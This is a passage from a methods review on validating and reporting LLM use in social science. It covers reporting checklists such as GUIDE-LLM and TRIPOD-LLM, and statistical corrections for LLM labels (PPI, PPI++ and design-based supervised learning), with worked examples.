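They keep autonomy low by splitting the task, either into steps that build on one another or into parallel questions about the same text. For the nurses' interviews, it might work like this:

| Step | Who does it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract quotations about workload | LLM | A program searches for each quotation in the transcript |
| Group them into themes | LLM proposes, researcher decides | She reads the quotations under each theme |
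| Apply the themes to all 200 interviews | LLM, with the option to abstain | She codes a random sample herself |
| Write the overall interpretation | LLM drafts, researcher revises | She traces each claim back to its quotations |

Telling a model explicitly that it may abstain can stop it from inventing evidence. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh asked GPT-5 to find support for a two-chamber parliament in a seventh-century letter of advice to a governor of Egypt, which contains none. Asked for 0 to 10 pieces of evidence, the model returned 5.3 on average. When the prompt added that the model could answer that there was no evidence, it returned none in all 50 runs. A judge that scored only fluency or coherence could have rated the invented evidence highly.

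In another test, they used a single prompt, two stages, or many smaller steps to look for limits on a ruler's power in the same letter. All three approaches reached the same overall conclusion, but the two that split the task gave more detail and left intermediate results that a person could check. Those two also scored 17 elements of constitutional government from 0 to 10, and their scores for each element were within two points of each other. GPT-5 produced both sets of scores, so their agreement shows consistency rather than correctness.

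The framework doesn't score the final interpretation, and two researchers could follow every step and still read the interviews differently. But they could see where their interpretations diverged, which is difficult when an LLM turns 200 transcripts into an essay in one step.

### Combining automatic and expert scores for data management plans

Some researchers build a scoring scheme for one kind of document. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires grant applicants to explain how they will store and share their data. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 draft these plans and found no established standard for evaluating them.

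They automatically compared the drafts with 26 human-written plans that NIH publishes as samples, using ROUGE to measure shared wording and SBERT to measure similar meaning. Then 21 experts, many of them librarians, each read a GPT draft, a Llama draft and a human-written plan without knowing which was which. The experts rated their satisfaction and marked specific problems, such as vague language or missing content.

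| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the sample plans (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.61 | |
| Similarity in wording (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.26 | |
| Experts satisfied or very satisfied | 19 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Problems marked | 48 | 153 | 147 |

The two models received almost equal automatic scores, but the experts saw a large difference between them. The experts also preferred the GPT drafts to the human-written plans, which undermines the automatic method because it treats those plans as the ideal. A draft that improved on a vague sample plan could lose points for differing from it.

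The marked problems are more useful than the satisfaction ratings alone because they show what to fix. For example, reviewers most often criticised the Llama drafts for lack of clarity. But only two or three experts read each plan, which is too few to distinguish a shared professional view from personal taste.

The experts also had no access to the full grant proposals, so they could judge whether a plan was clear and complete, but not whether it suited the project. For example, a well-written draft could promise to share interview recordings even though the participants had agreed to be recorded on condition of confidentiality, and only the applicants could catch that mistake.

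## Reporting checklists for behavioural and social science

Like the experts who reviewed the data management plans, readers of a published study can judge only what the authors wrote down. If the authors don't say which model they used or how they handled refusals, nobody else can find out. A reporting checklist lists the details authors should disclose.

Two reporting checklists now cover LLMs in social science. Abdurahman and colleagues included one in their April 2025 primer, and a much larger group published the other, GUIDE-LLM, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026.

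### Required and optional steps in the primer

The primer's checklist has 12 questions, for studies in which an LLM codes data or simulates people.

| Category | Questions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Did the researchers register their methods? Is the plan clear? Do they explain any departures from it? | Optional |
| Replication materials | Are the code, prompts, settings and human labels available? Does the code run and give the published results? How do the researchers deal with randomness? | Required |
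| Model stability and access | Does the model change over time? Can other people use it? | Required |
| Validation and justification | Do the outputs match human data or another ground truth? Do the results need to hold across prompts and settings? Is the data processing clear? Could it favour the desired result? | Required |

Researchers must answer the "required" questions, but they often don't need to give a particular answer. They may use a model that changes over time if they record its exact name and the dates, explain why they need it and discuss the limitations. Repeating the main findings with a stable model is optional. Researchers may also rely on a single prompt if they can justify it, for example by reporting its accuracy on human-labelled texts.

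Preregistration is optional partly because researchers often need to improve a prompt after seeing its first results. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest an alternative. A researcher studying gender differences in emotional language, for example, can hand-code a sample and show that the LLM is accurate and errs no more often on women's texts than on men's. This would answer the suspicion that she tried prompts until one produced a difference. But the sample has to be large enough to contain enough errors to compare. At 90% accuracy, 200 texts would contain about 20 errors, and a split of 13 to 7 between women's and men's texts could easily be chance.

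### Randomness, model updates and human data

The primer advises researchers who run each text through a model several times to report the majority vote and the distribution of labels for categories, or the mean and standard deviation for ratings. Researchers who fix the random seed instead should first test that this makes the outputs repeatable, because with some commercial models it doesn't always. Peer reviewers who rerun the code should expect small differences, and only large ones should reduce their confidence in the results.

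Updates can change a model much more than randomness does. Abdurahman and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51% in three months of 2023. Its average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about four, probably because an update had stopped it from reasoning step by step when asked. Abdurahman and colleagues therefore prefer models that researchers can download and keep. Users of a commercial model should at least report the full version name, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "gpt-4-turbo", as psychologists report the edition of a scale.

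For the comparison with human data, the primer advises researchers to choose the sample in advance, either at random or stratified by relevant groups, so that they can't pick texts on which the model happens to do well. It also advises them to check whether the model's errors are related to what they are studying. One older language model gave "I am a person with mental illness" a toxicity score of 0.62 out of 1, but "I am a tall person" only 0.03. Anyone who used it to study discussions of disability would have overestimated how toxic they were.

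An appendix applies the checklist to an invented study of moral language in posts about immigration. GPT-4o labels each post five times, and the researchers compare the majority labels with human codes for 1,000 random posts. They report 90% accuracy, an F1 of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.75, and call this sufficient because human coders typically agree with each other about as well.

The researchers in the example choose their prompt using a small part of the human-coded posts, then appear to compute the final score on all the posts, including those. This inflates the score slightly, so readers shouldn't copy this step.

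### How GUIDE-LLM's 29 candidate items became 14

Five people wrote the primer. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) instead had experts vote on the items in GUIDE-LLM, the checklist in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire independently, the organisers revise it, and the experts answer again.

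A core team of ten drafted 29 items from earlier studies, methods papers and existing checklists. In the first round, in September and October 2025, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The item on the exact model scored highest, at 1.8. The team deleted the item on environmental impact, the only one to score below zero, and then merged six items into others they overlapped with, leaving 22.

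In the second round, which ended in March 2026, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes (at least 54) to stay in. Fourteen items passed, and an item on sharing conversation transcripts fell one vote short.

The table lists the 14 items with the share of experts who voted for each. The last column shows what the researcher with 20,000 posts might enter if she used Model B from the first section.

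| Group | Item | Votes | Her entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose | 97.5% | Labelling 20,000 posts as offensive or not |
| | Degree of automation | 73.8% | Fully automated, apart from the check below |
| Model | Name, version, date and source | 100% | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Meta), downloaded from Hugging Face on 2 March 2026 |
| | Access and context | 85.0% | On a university computer, with a separate call for each post |
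| | Settings | 93.8% | Temperature 0, at most 5 tokens, one run |
| | Customisation | 83.8% | None |
| | Memory between sessions | 78.8% | No |
| Prompts | Exact prompt | 98.8% | Full text in the appendix; the third version tried |
| | System-wide instructions | 87.5% | None |
| Data and privacy | Personal or sensitive data | 75.0% | Public posts with usernames removed |
| Validation and interpretation | Human validation | 85.0% | Yes. Two assistants coded 100 random posts independently (kappa 0.75) and settled disagreements. The model's precision was 0.67, its recall 0.80 and its kappa 0.69 |
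| | Post-processing | 77.5% | A script read the first digit of each reply and dropped 140 posts without one |
| Reproducibility | Code shared | 85.0% | Yes, with a link |
| Competing interests | Funding and other ties | 72.5% | None |

With these details, another team could download the same model and repeat the labelling with the same prompt. A reader could also tell that the dropped posts can't have mattered much to the overall count, because even if all 140 were offensive, the share of offensive posts would rise by less than one percentage point. The precision of 0.67 means that about a third of the flagged posts in the sample were false alarms.

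But the reader wouldn't know how far to trust the recall of 0.80. It is based on only ten offensive posts, and nothing in the checklist prompts her to report that number. The reader also couldn't tell whether the model makes more mistakes on posts about sport than on posts about politics, or whether another model would have led to the same conclusion.

The most surprising gap is that none of the 14 items requires a definition of the concept. If her prompt were only "Is this post offensive? Answer 1 or 0", she could report it word for word and complete the checklist without deciding whether friendly swearing counts as offensive.

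### What became optional

Eight items failed the second vote. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept them as optional items in the online version.

| Optional item | Votes to include |
|---|---|
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% |
| Bias or other systematic differences that could affect the conclusions | 60.0% |
| Risk of training-data leakage (contamination) | 56.2% |
| Ethical implications | 56.2% |
| Computing resources | 55.0% |
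| Justification for the choice of model | 53.8% |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8% |
| Reasons for the design of the prompt | 36.2% |

Most of the excluded items had majority support. Several experts told the organisers informally that they still considered these items important, but had voted for items that apply to nearly every study.

This explains the result for leakage fairly well. Leakage is a minor risk when a researcher tests a model against her own unpublished labels, but a much greater one when the model takes a well-known psychological test, because its training data may contain both the questions and the usual answers. Even then, the optional item may reveal little, since GUIDE-LLM's template has boxes for "Yes", "No" and "N/A" but no space to describe what the researchers did.

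The explanation is less convincing for bias. Almost any study that compares groups can reach a wrong conclusion if the model's errors differ between them, as they did when prompt B labelled the posts about sport and politics. The optional item on bias suggests subgroup analyses, which would have exposed the problem, but a researcher who completed only the 14 core items could miss it.

Comparison with other models is also relevant to most labelling studies, because Baumann and colleagues often got different conclusions from different models. The time and money it takes may be why fewer than half the experts wanted it in a minimum standard, but a small comparison on the hand-coded posts would take little of either.

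The panel was probably right to leave out the reasons for a prompt's design. Atreja and colleagues found no design that worked best everywhere, so a good score on human-labelled posts is better evidence for a prompt than a good argument for its wording. The reasons for choosing a model are more useful. For instance, a researcher may have chosen a weaker model to keep sensitive interviews on her own computer.

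Some of this material remains in the explanatory notes to the core items. The note on prompts asks researchers to document how they refined the prompt and whether they did so after seeing interim outputs. The note on the model's name encourages them to mention other models they tested. These notes could expose some selective reporting, but the panel reviewed them without voting on them, and a hurried author can easily skip them.

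### Reporting a check and passing one

GUIDE-LLM's note on human validation calls for researchers to report who the reviewers were, how many took part and whether they worked independently. It also covers how the researchers selected the outputs, which measures they used, how well the reviewers agreed and how disagreements were resolved. It does not require a particular method, sample size or passing score.

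All three of these answers would therefore complete the item:

- "No."
- "Yes. The first author read 20 labels, and they looked right."
- "Yes. Two coders labelled 400 random posts without seeing the model's labels. Recall was 0.81 for politics and 0.79 for sport."

Only the third gives much reason to trust a comparison between politics and sport. The second is weak because 20 posts would include only about two offensive ones, and because the author had already seen the model's labels. An editor who checked only whether the item was complete would accept all three.

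Feuerriegel and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that checking everything by hand can be impractical in large exploratory projects, that human labels can introduce bias, and that standards for validation are still developing. A single pass mark would make little sense for a checklist that covers chatbots, simulated participants and literature searches as well as labelling. Even within labelling, the errors that remain at a kappa of 0.70 could be harmless in one study and reverse the finding in another.

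The primer goes slightly further by telling researchers to discuss whether their accuracy is sufficient. But it doesn't set a minimum either, so authors still judge their own work. A badly validated study can satisfy both documents as long as it is reported honestly.

A ticked box doesn't show how thorough the validation was. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had ten LLMs rate how it would feel to win or lose money. On their completed checklist, they ticked "Yes" for human validation and explained that the first author watched the responses arrive and spot-checked some of the saved rows, with no second reviewer and no formal annotation.

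This isn't a fault in the study. The responses were themselves the object of research, so there were no labels to compare with human ones, and the author openly describes the check. But anyone counting ticks across many papers would put it in the same category as the independent coding of 3,000 posts.

The rest of their checklist is more informative. Their entry on post-processing reports that 33 ratings and 39 choices are missing, and that a script corrected some errors in reading the answers. Few readers would think to ask about such errors. According to the paper, they occurred because the program took the last number in each response as the rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes answered first and then explained, so the program recorded a number from the explanation.

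### Criticisms and replies

The most common objection to reporting checklists is that they encourage box-ticking. The review *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* calls for reporting guidelines for LLMs but also describes this worry. Some qualitative researchers fear that standard forms oversimplify work that depends on interpretation and context.

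Feuerriegel and colleagues concede that authors can game any checklist. They say they kept theirs short for this reason, and that authors frequently leave out even the exact model version or the prompt. The journal audit supports them about model versions, since many papers gave only a name such as "ChatGPT". It supports the item on post-processing even more strongly, because only four of the 27 papers explained how they turned a reply into a number or category.

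Lagisz (2026) argues in *Ten simple rules for developing a reporting appraisal tool* that reporting guidelines help authors write papers but are poorly suited to judging them, which requires a short tool that gives repeatable results. GUIDE-LLM is for both authors and peer reviewers. It is short enough for reviewers, but two of them could easily disagree about whether an answer such as "the first author read 20 labels" is adequate.

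Others may object that the people who wrote the checklist also approved it. Everyone who wrote the article took part in the Delphi study, and the organisers offered co-authorship as an incentive. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge the risk but note that such overlap is common in Delphi studies and that the experts answered independently, without seeing interim results.

The vote counts suggest that the items that passed had support beyond the drafters. The least popular of them, on competing interests, received 58 of 80 votes. Even if all ten drafters voted for it, 48 of the other 70 experts (69%) did too, which is still above the threshold. The drafters had more influence over what the panel could vote on. Experts could suggest new items in the first round, but the team adopted none of the few suggestions. A definition of the concept was not among the original 29 items, so the panel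 never voted on it.

The panel also included few sociologists. In the first round, four experts (5.9%) named sociology as one of their fields, compared with 34% for psychology and 54% for AI and machine learning. Feuerriegel and colleagues found largely similar voting across disciplines and leave room for individual fields to add extensions, but four people are too few to show what sociologists want. There may have been few sociologists to invite, since the organisers recruited people who had published on LLMs, and Desai and colleagues found no qualifying studies in three leading sociology journals.

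The organisers added 12 experts from Asia, Latin America and the Middle East for the second round, but 68 of the 80 voters were still in North America or Europe.

No checklist can solve hidden model changes. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible with a company's online model, because the company can update it without notice and its calculations can vary even at temperature zero. He proposes a reporting standard for articles and replication packages, with guidance for the data editors who check them, and recommends treating each output as one draw from a distribution. Feuerriegel and colleagues agree that reporting the settings doesn't guarantee reproducibility, but they call doing so a necessary first step.

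Marks and Vollberg ran into several of these problems. They reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. OpenRouter doesn't offer fixed model versions or report which temperature a model used. They requested a temperature of 0.5 throughout, but three of the ten models may have run at a different setting. Another model disappeared from the service before the main data collection, so they used older results for it.

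They disclosed all of this and published the raw responses. Other researchers can therefore check how the program parsed the responses and repeat the statistics, even though they can't recreate the responses exactly. For studies that use commercial models, saving every output is probably more useful than recording every setting. GUIDE-LLM mentions logs and transcripts in its note on sharing code, but the core item covers only code.

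### TRIPOD-LLM in medicine

Medical researchers have a longer checklist. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 main items and 50 subitems, also developed through a Delphi process. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and whether the rest apply depends on the study's design and task.

Many TRIPOD-LLM items concern patients, such as who they were and where the LLM would fit into their care, and social scientists can ignore most of these. But TRIPOD-LLM is stricter than GUIDE-LLM about human labels. It has separate subitems for the annotation guidelines, the number of annotators and their background, whereas GUIDE-LLM covers such details in the explanatory note on validation. A sociologist who wants her human coding to be easy to assess could use these three subitems.

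A longer list is also harder to complete. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), a study of a drug for a rare genetic disorder, lists only the TRIPOD-LLM items it addresses and states that the list is incomplete. It marks its entries on annotation guidelines and the number of annotators as partial. These disclosures let readers see gaps that ticks alone would hide.

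Medical journals have more experience enforcing such checklists. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), many journals now require reporting guidelines, but *CheckSupport* (2026) describes these guidelines as widely endorsed but often not fully implemented, partly because completing them takes so much work.

CheckSupport uses an LLM on the author's own computer to choose a suitable reporting checklist and fill it in from the manuscript. This could save time and reveal omissions before submission, but it can't recover a model version that nobody recorded. For this reason, GUIDE-LLM's instructions recommend completing its checklist during the research.

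### Who uses GUIDE-LLM

No journal seems to require GUIDE-LLM yet. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it as a comment article, but this does not oblige other authors to use it. LMU OSC's *OSC Members Contribute to GUIDE-LLM Reporting Guidelines* (2026) mentions that a Munich research centre and a data newsletter had highlighted the checklist, but this publicity does not show that researchers are using it.

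GUIDE-LLM's website links to four papers with completed checklists. The papers cover funding for global health, corporate sustainability, the detection of harmful content, and gender bias in LLMs' moral judgements. Each shares at least one author with the GUIDE-LLM article, so they are more useful as examples than as evidence of wider adoption. Marks and Vollberg did not help write the checklist, so their paper is a small sign of independent use.

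GUIDE-LLM came out in June 2026, so most studies begun since then have probably not been published yet. Repeating the journal audit in a year or two would be a good test of whether the checklist improves reporting. If the share of papers that report how they handled refusals and unusable answers had risen well above ten of 27, the checklist would plausibly be part of the reason, especially if the increase were largest among papers that used it.

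## Correcting model labels with a human-coded sample

Readers can learn from a completed checklist how a researcher validated her labels, but not how much the remaining errors changed her result. Statisticians have proposed that she use a hand-coded sample to measure the errors in the LLM's labels and remove their effect from her final estimate, rather than to certify that the labels are good enough. The estimate can then be valid even if many labels are wrong, so she doesn't need to set a minimum accuracy, although poor labels will widen her confidence interval.

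### How label errors bias a comparison

The share of posts that an LLM flags as offensive mixes correct flags with false alarms:

share flagged = (recall × share offensive) + (false alarm rate × share harmless)

In the earlier comparison of politics and sports posts, prompt B had the same recall for both groups but a higher false alarm rate for sport:

- politics: (0.80 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.90) = 9.8%
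- sport: (0.80 × 0.10) + (0.06 × 0.90) = 13.4%

The 3.6-point gap comes entirely from false alarms, although the LLM labelled 94.4% of the posts correctly. Labelling more posts would only make the false result look more certain. With 10,000 posts per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.7 to 4.5 points.

Errors that are equally common in both groups cause a milder problem. If the false alarm rate were also 2% for sport, every real difference would shrink to 78% of its size (0.80 minus 0.02), so a 5-point gap would measure 3.9 points.

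In a regression with several explanatory variables, these effects are hard to predict. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated such a regression with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference for an average

The simplest correction applies to an average, such as the share of offensive posts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their method *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI). Survey statisticians have long known this version of it as the difference estimator. The researcher hand-codes a random sample of n posts and has the LLM label those posts as well as the N others:

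corrected average = (average LLM label over the N uncoded posts) + (average of human label minus LLM label over the n coded posts)

Suppose human coders label 500 of her 20,000 posts, and the LLM flags 12% of the other 19,500. Among the 500, the coders find 53 offensive posts. The LLM misses 9 of these and wrongly flags 18 others, so it flags 62 in total. That is 9 too many, or 1.8% of 500, so the corrected share of offensive posts is 12.0 − 1.8 = 10.2%.

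The method works because the sample is random. Let A be the share that the LLM flags among all such posts and H the share that human coders would call offensive. On average over many random samples, the first part of the formula equals A and the second equals H − A, so their sum equals H, whatever A is. An LLM that flagged far too many posts would do so in the coded sample too, and the error would cancel. Any single estimate can still differ from H by chance.

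The size of that chance error follows from the variance:

variance = (variance of the LLM labels / N) + (variance of human minus LLM labels / n)

In her case the variance is 0.106/19,500 + 0.054/500, or about 0.000113. Its square root, the standard error, is 1.06 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 2.1 points on each side. With the 500 human labels alone, the variance would be 0.095/500 and the interval would extend 2.7 points on each side.

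Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, and labelling more posts with the LLM can't reduce it. She would have to code more posts by hand or find an LLM that agrees with the human coders more often.

### The tuning weight in PPI++

Plain PPI can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. It helps only if the difference between the human and LLM labels has a lower variance than the human labels themselves. For yes-or-no labels, the variance of that difference is roughly the share of posts on which the two disagree. If 10% of posts are offensive, the variance of the human labels is 0.09, so PPI helps only if the LLM disagrees with the coders on fewer than about 9% of posts. If 2% are offensive, the limit is about 2%.

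Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fix this in *PPI++* with a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = (average human label in the coded sample) + λ × (average LLM label over the uncoded posts − average LLM label over the coded posts)

At λ = 0 the researcher ignores the LLM, and at λ = 1 she has plain PPI. In her sample, the LLM flagged 12.4% of the coded posts but 12.0% of the rest. By chance, she probably drew slightly too many offensive posts, so she should lower the human figure a little. The best weight is

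λ = covariance of human and LLM labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the LLM labels)

which comes to 0.69 here. The estimate is therefore 10.6 + 0.69 × (12.0 − 12.4) = 10.3%. If the true share is 10%, the four possible approaches compare like this:

| Approach | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels alone | 12.0% | 11.5% to 12.5% |
| Human labels alone | 10.6% | 7.9% to 13.3% |
| PPI | 10.2% | 8.1% to 12.3% |
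| PPI++ | 10.3% | 8.5% to 12.2% |

The LLM labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, and it is the only one that misses the true value.

With the best weight λ, the variance of the estimate equals the variance from using human labels alone multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between human and LLM labels. This factor can't exceed 1, so with a large enough sample PPI++ is never worse than ignoring the LLM. In simulations with 10,000 unlabelled items, PPI++ performed like plain PPI when the predictions were very accurate and like human labels alone when they were very noisy. At noise levels in between, it beat both. The guarantee is weaker for small samples, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few posts.

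*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses a tuned version of prediction-powered inference (PPI) to build profiles of residents' language from their messages, because plain PPI removes bias but doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate.

### A sentiment example with 200 human labels

In his 2026 talk, Overton demonstrated PPI++ on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences that people have rated from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). He took 2,210 sentences, treated 200 as hand-coded and had Qwen 3.5 rate the other 2,010. People had rated all 2,210 sentences, so he knew the true average.

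| Approach | Average rating | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.160 | 1.975 to 2.345 | 0.369 |
| PPI++ | 2.055 | 1.954 to 2.156 | 0.202 |
| True average | 2.053 | | |

The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Overton would have needed (0.369/0.202)² × 200, or about 670, labels to narrow the interval from 0.369 to 0.202 by hand-coding alone, roughly 470 more than he needed with the LLM.

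The estimate's closeness to the true average is partly luck. An interval of this width implies a standard error of about 0.05, so an error of 0.002 is unusually small. One sample also can't show that the intervals are valid. That would require drawing many samples of 200 sentences and counting how often the interval contains 2.053. The reduction in the interval's width is more informative. By the variance formula, it implies that the LLM's ratings correlated with the human ones at about 0.88.

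Few social science concepts are as easy for an LLM as the sentiment of a film review. The same formula gives the value of 200 hand-coded posts out of 20,000 at other correlations:

| Correlation between human and LLM labels | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 270 |
| 0.7 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 1,010 |

Model B from the first section, which was 94% accurate, had a correlation of about 0.7 with the human coders. Its labels would nearly double the value of the coders' work. Labels from an LLM with a correlation of 0.3 would add almost nothing, though with PPI++ they would do little harm.

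### Design-based supervised learning for regressions

PPI also works for regressions, but its basic form assumes a simple random sample. Egami and colleagues designed their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), for researchers who run regressions on labelled texts and may want to code some kinds of text more heavily than others. It has four steps:

1. Choose the posts to hand-code at random, with a known probability for each post. The probabilities may differ, but none may be zero.
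2. Train a simple statistical model to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information, such as the topic. To keep a post's own human label out of its prediction, split the data into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.
3. Replace every label with a corrected value, called a pseudo-outcome.
4. Run the regression on the pseudo-outcomes.

For an uncoded post, the pseudo-outcome is just the prediction. For a coded post, it is

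prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of coding

Suppose the model's prediction is 0.7 for every post in a group, and the researcher codes one post in 20. A coded post's pseudo-outcome is 0.7 + 0.3/0.05 = 6.7 if the human label is 1, and 0.7 − 0.7/0.05 = −13.3 if it is 0. Both values fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, but only their averages matter. If half of the posts are offensive, the coded ones average −3.3. The uncoded posts keep the value 0.7, so the average for the whole group is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × (−3.3) = 0.5, which is the correct share.

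Dividing by the probability also lets her oversample. She might code 250 of the 2,400 posts that the LLM flagged and 250 of the 17,600 that it didn't. If the coders find 178 offensive posts in the first set and 5 in the second, then 37% of the coded posts are offensive, but that isn't a useful estimate for all 20,000 posts. Each coded post from the first set represents 9.6 posts, and each from the second represents 70.4. The weighted total is 178 × 9.6 + 5 × 70.4, or about 2,060 posts, which is 10.3%. If she coded only flagged posts, she would find none of the offensive posts that the LLM missed, and weighting couldn't correct for that.

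For a comparison of two groups, the correction amounts to measuring the LLM's errors in each group separately. If the researcher hand-coded 500 of the 10,000 posts on each subject, the correction would, on average, remove prompt B's false gap of 3.6 points. The corrected estimates from prompts A and B would centre on the same value, so she would also gain less by trying prompts until one supports her hypothesis.

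But the interval would extend about 3 points on each side instead of 0.9. If sports posts really were 3 points more offensive, she would miss the difference about half the time.

### What tests of the corrections found

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In the largest test, they used 10,000 bills from the US Congress to estimate how a legislator's party, chamber and ideology relate to whether a bill concerns the economy. Only DSL and the human labels alone gave both low bias and valid confidence intervals. With GPT-3's labels, DSL's typical error was 14% smaller than that of the human labels alone, and 31% smaller when the prompt included five solved examples.

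The other 17 tests estimated how common each category was. Each test used 100 human labels, and the nine sets that the paper reports in full had about 500 texts each. Four of those nine sets show the range of results. Typical error means the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Task | LLM accuracy | Bias of LLM labels alone | Typical error, human labels alone | Typical error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
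| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL removed the bias in all four cases, even when most of the LLM's labels were wrong. But it added little to the human labels when the LLM was poor. For misinformation, 100 human labels with DSL were as useful as about 135 without it, and for toxicity, about 104. The LLM was Flan-UL2, which is now very old, and a current one would probably do better on most of these tasks.

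Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two corrections in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They ran logistic regressions on product reviews, news articles, biographies and German social media posts, with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Phi-4 and BERT, an older kind of language model. They repeated each test 250 times.

On average, both methods came closer to the result of labelling everything by hand than a small set of human labels did alone, and DSL usually beat PPI. But on the news dataset, DSL did worse than both PPI and the human labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out several technical faults but couldn't explain this, and agreement between the human and LLM labels didn't predict it. One remaining possibility is that dividing by small probabilities made the estimates unstable,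 as the value of −13.3 above suggests it might.

Baumann and colleagues report the least encouraging results in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They tested DSL and confidence-driven inference, a relative of PPI in which researchers hand-code more of the texts the LLM is unsure about. Both methods reduced false positives to the intended rate, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Human labels alone often controlled false positives just as well, with a false positive rate of around 10% from only 100 labels.

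Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Analyses that use uncorrected LLM labels detect more real effects partly because their confidence intervals are too narrow, which also produces the false positives. A researcher who codes 100 texts can't expect to find small effects, with or without a correction.

Desai and colleagues conclude that such corrections tend to bring small improvements and may not help in a given study. That fits the tests with weak labels, but Overton's example shows that the gain can be large when the LLM is good. The researcher can use the sample she has already coded to find out which case applies, by checking the correlation or comparing the two intervals.

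The corrections also take little time or money beyond the hand-coding. Halterman and Keith imagine a political scientist who spends two weeks writing a codebook, one day hand-coding a random sample and $10 on the LLM. A colleague who refuses to use an LLM needs two years, including one to obtain a grant.

### How many posts to hand-code

The answer depends on how precise the final estimate must be. For an average over a very large set of posts, the number is roughly

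n = (1.96 / margin)² × variance of the human labels × (1 − ρ²)

To estimate a share of about 10% to within 2 points, the researcher would need about 860 human labels without an LLM, or about 440 with LLM labels that correlate with the human labels at 0.7. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many human labels. Estimating the difference between two equally sized groups to within 2 points would also take four times as many, or about 1,760 even with the LLM labels. A sample large enough to report a kappa may therefore be far too small for the study's main comparison.

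She can estimate the correlation from a pilot sample of perhaps 100 posts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a free R package, pppower, for planning the final sample size. Its case studies are biomedical, so she would have to supply her own figures for text.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues started at 200 human labels because the corrections became unstable below that. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 labels, DSL's 95% intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 tasks. That is impressive for so few labels, but up to 14% of the intervals may still have missed the true value, instead of the expected 5%.

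Rare categories need many more human labels. Suppose 1% of posts contain a threat and the LLM misses one threat in five. One post in 500 is then a missed threat, and a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the correction would assume that the LLM missed nothing, and the interval would be too narrow. The researcher would have to code about 5,000 randomly chosen posts to find ten missed threats.

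Oversampling can help if she knows where the misses are likely to be. She could code more of the unflagged posts that contain violent words and record the sampling probabilities for DSL. Coding more flagged posts would help her measure false alarms but not misses.

### Which human labels can support a correction

The coded posts must be a probability sample from the set under study, not the first 500 in the file or a collection of difficult cases. A sample of last year's posts can't correct labels for this year's if the topics or slang have changed.

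For the correction, as for a final accuracy score, the researcher needs posts that she didn't use to refine her prompt. Otherwise the correction will probably be too small. Halterman and Keith likewise say that a labelled text can be used to train the model or to correct its labels, but not both.

Correcting model labels this way also assumes that the human labels are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) tests what happens when they are wrong. In its simulations, two coders labelled a random 10% of 50,000 items and tended to mislabel the same difficult ones. When DSL used the coders' majority label, its 95% intervals for a regression coefficient never contained the true value. The estimated overall share of positive items was almost right on average, so checking it wouldn't have exposed the problem.

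They solve this by correcting the human coders' labels before using them to correct the LLM's. An expert decides the correct label for a random sample of the human-coded items, and the researcher uses these labels to correct the coders. The expert can concentrate on items where the coders disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because coders can make the same mistake.

This restored valid intervals in all three simulated scenarios. Compared with using only the expert's labels, it reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest scenario, 10% in the middle one and about 1% in the hardest, where the coders' labels contained little information. In a test on 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the error was about 15% lower, although the "truth" there was the judgement of a separate group of crowdworkers.

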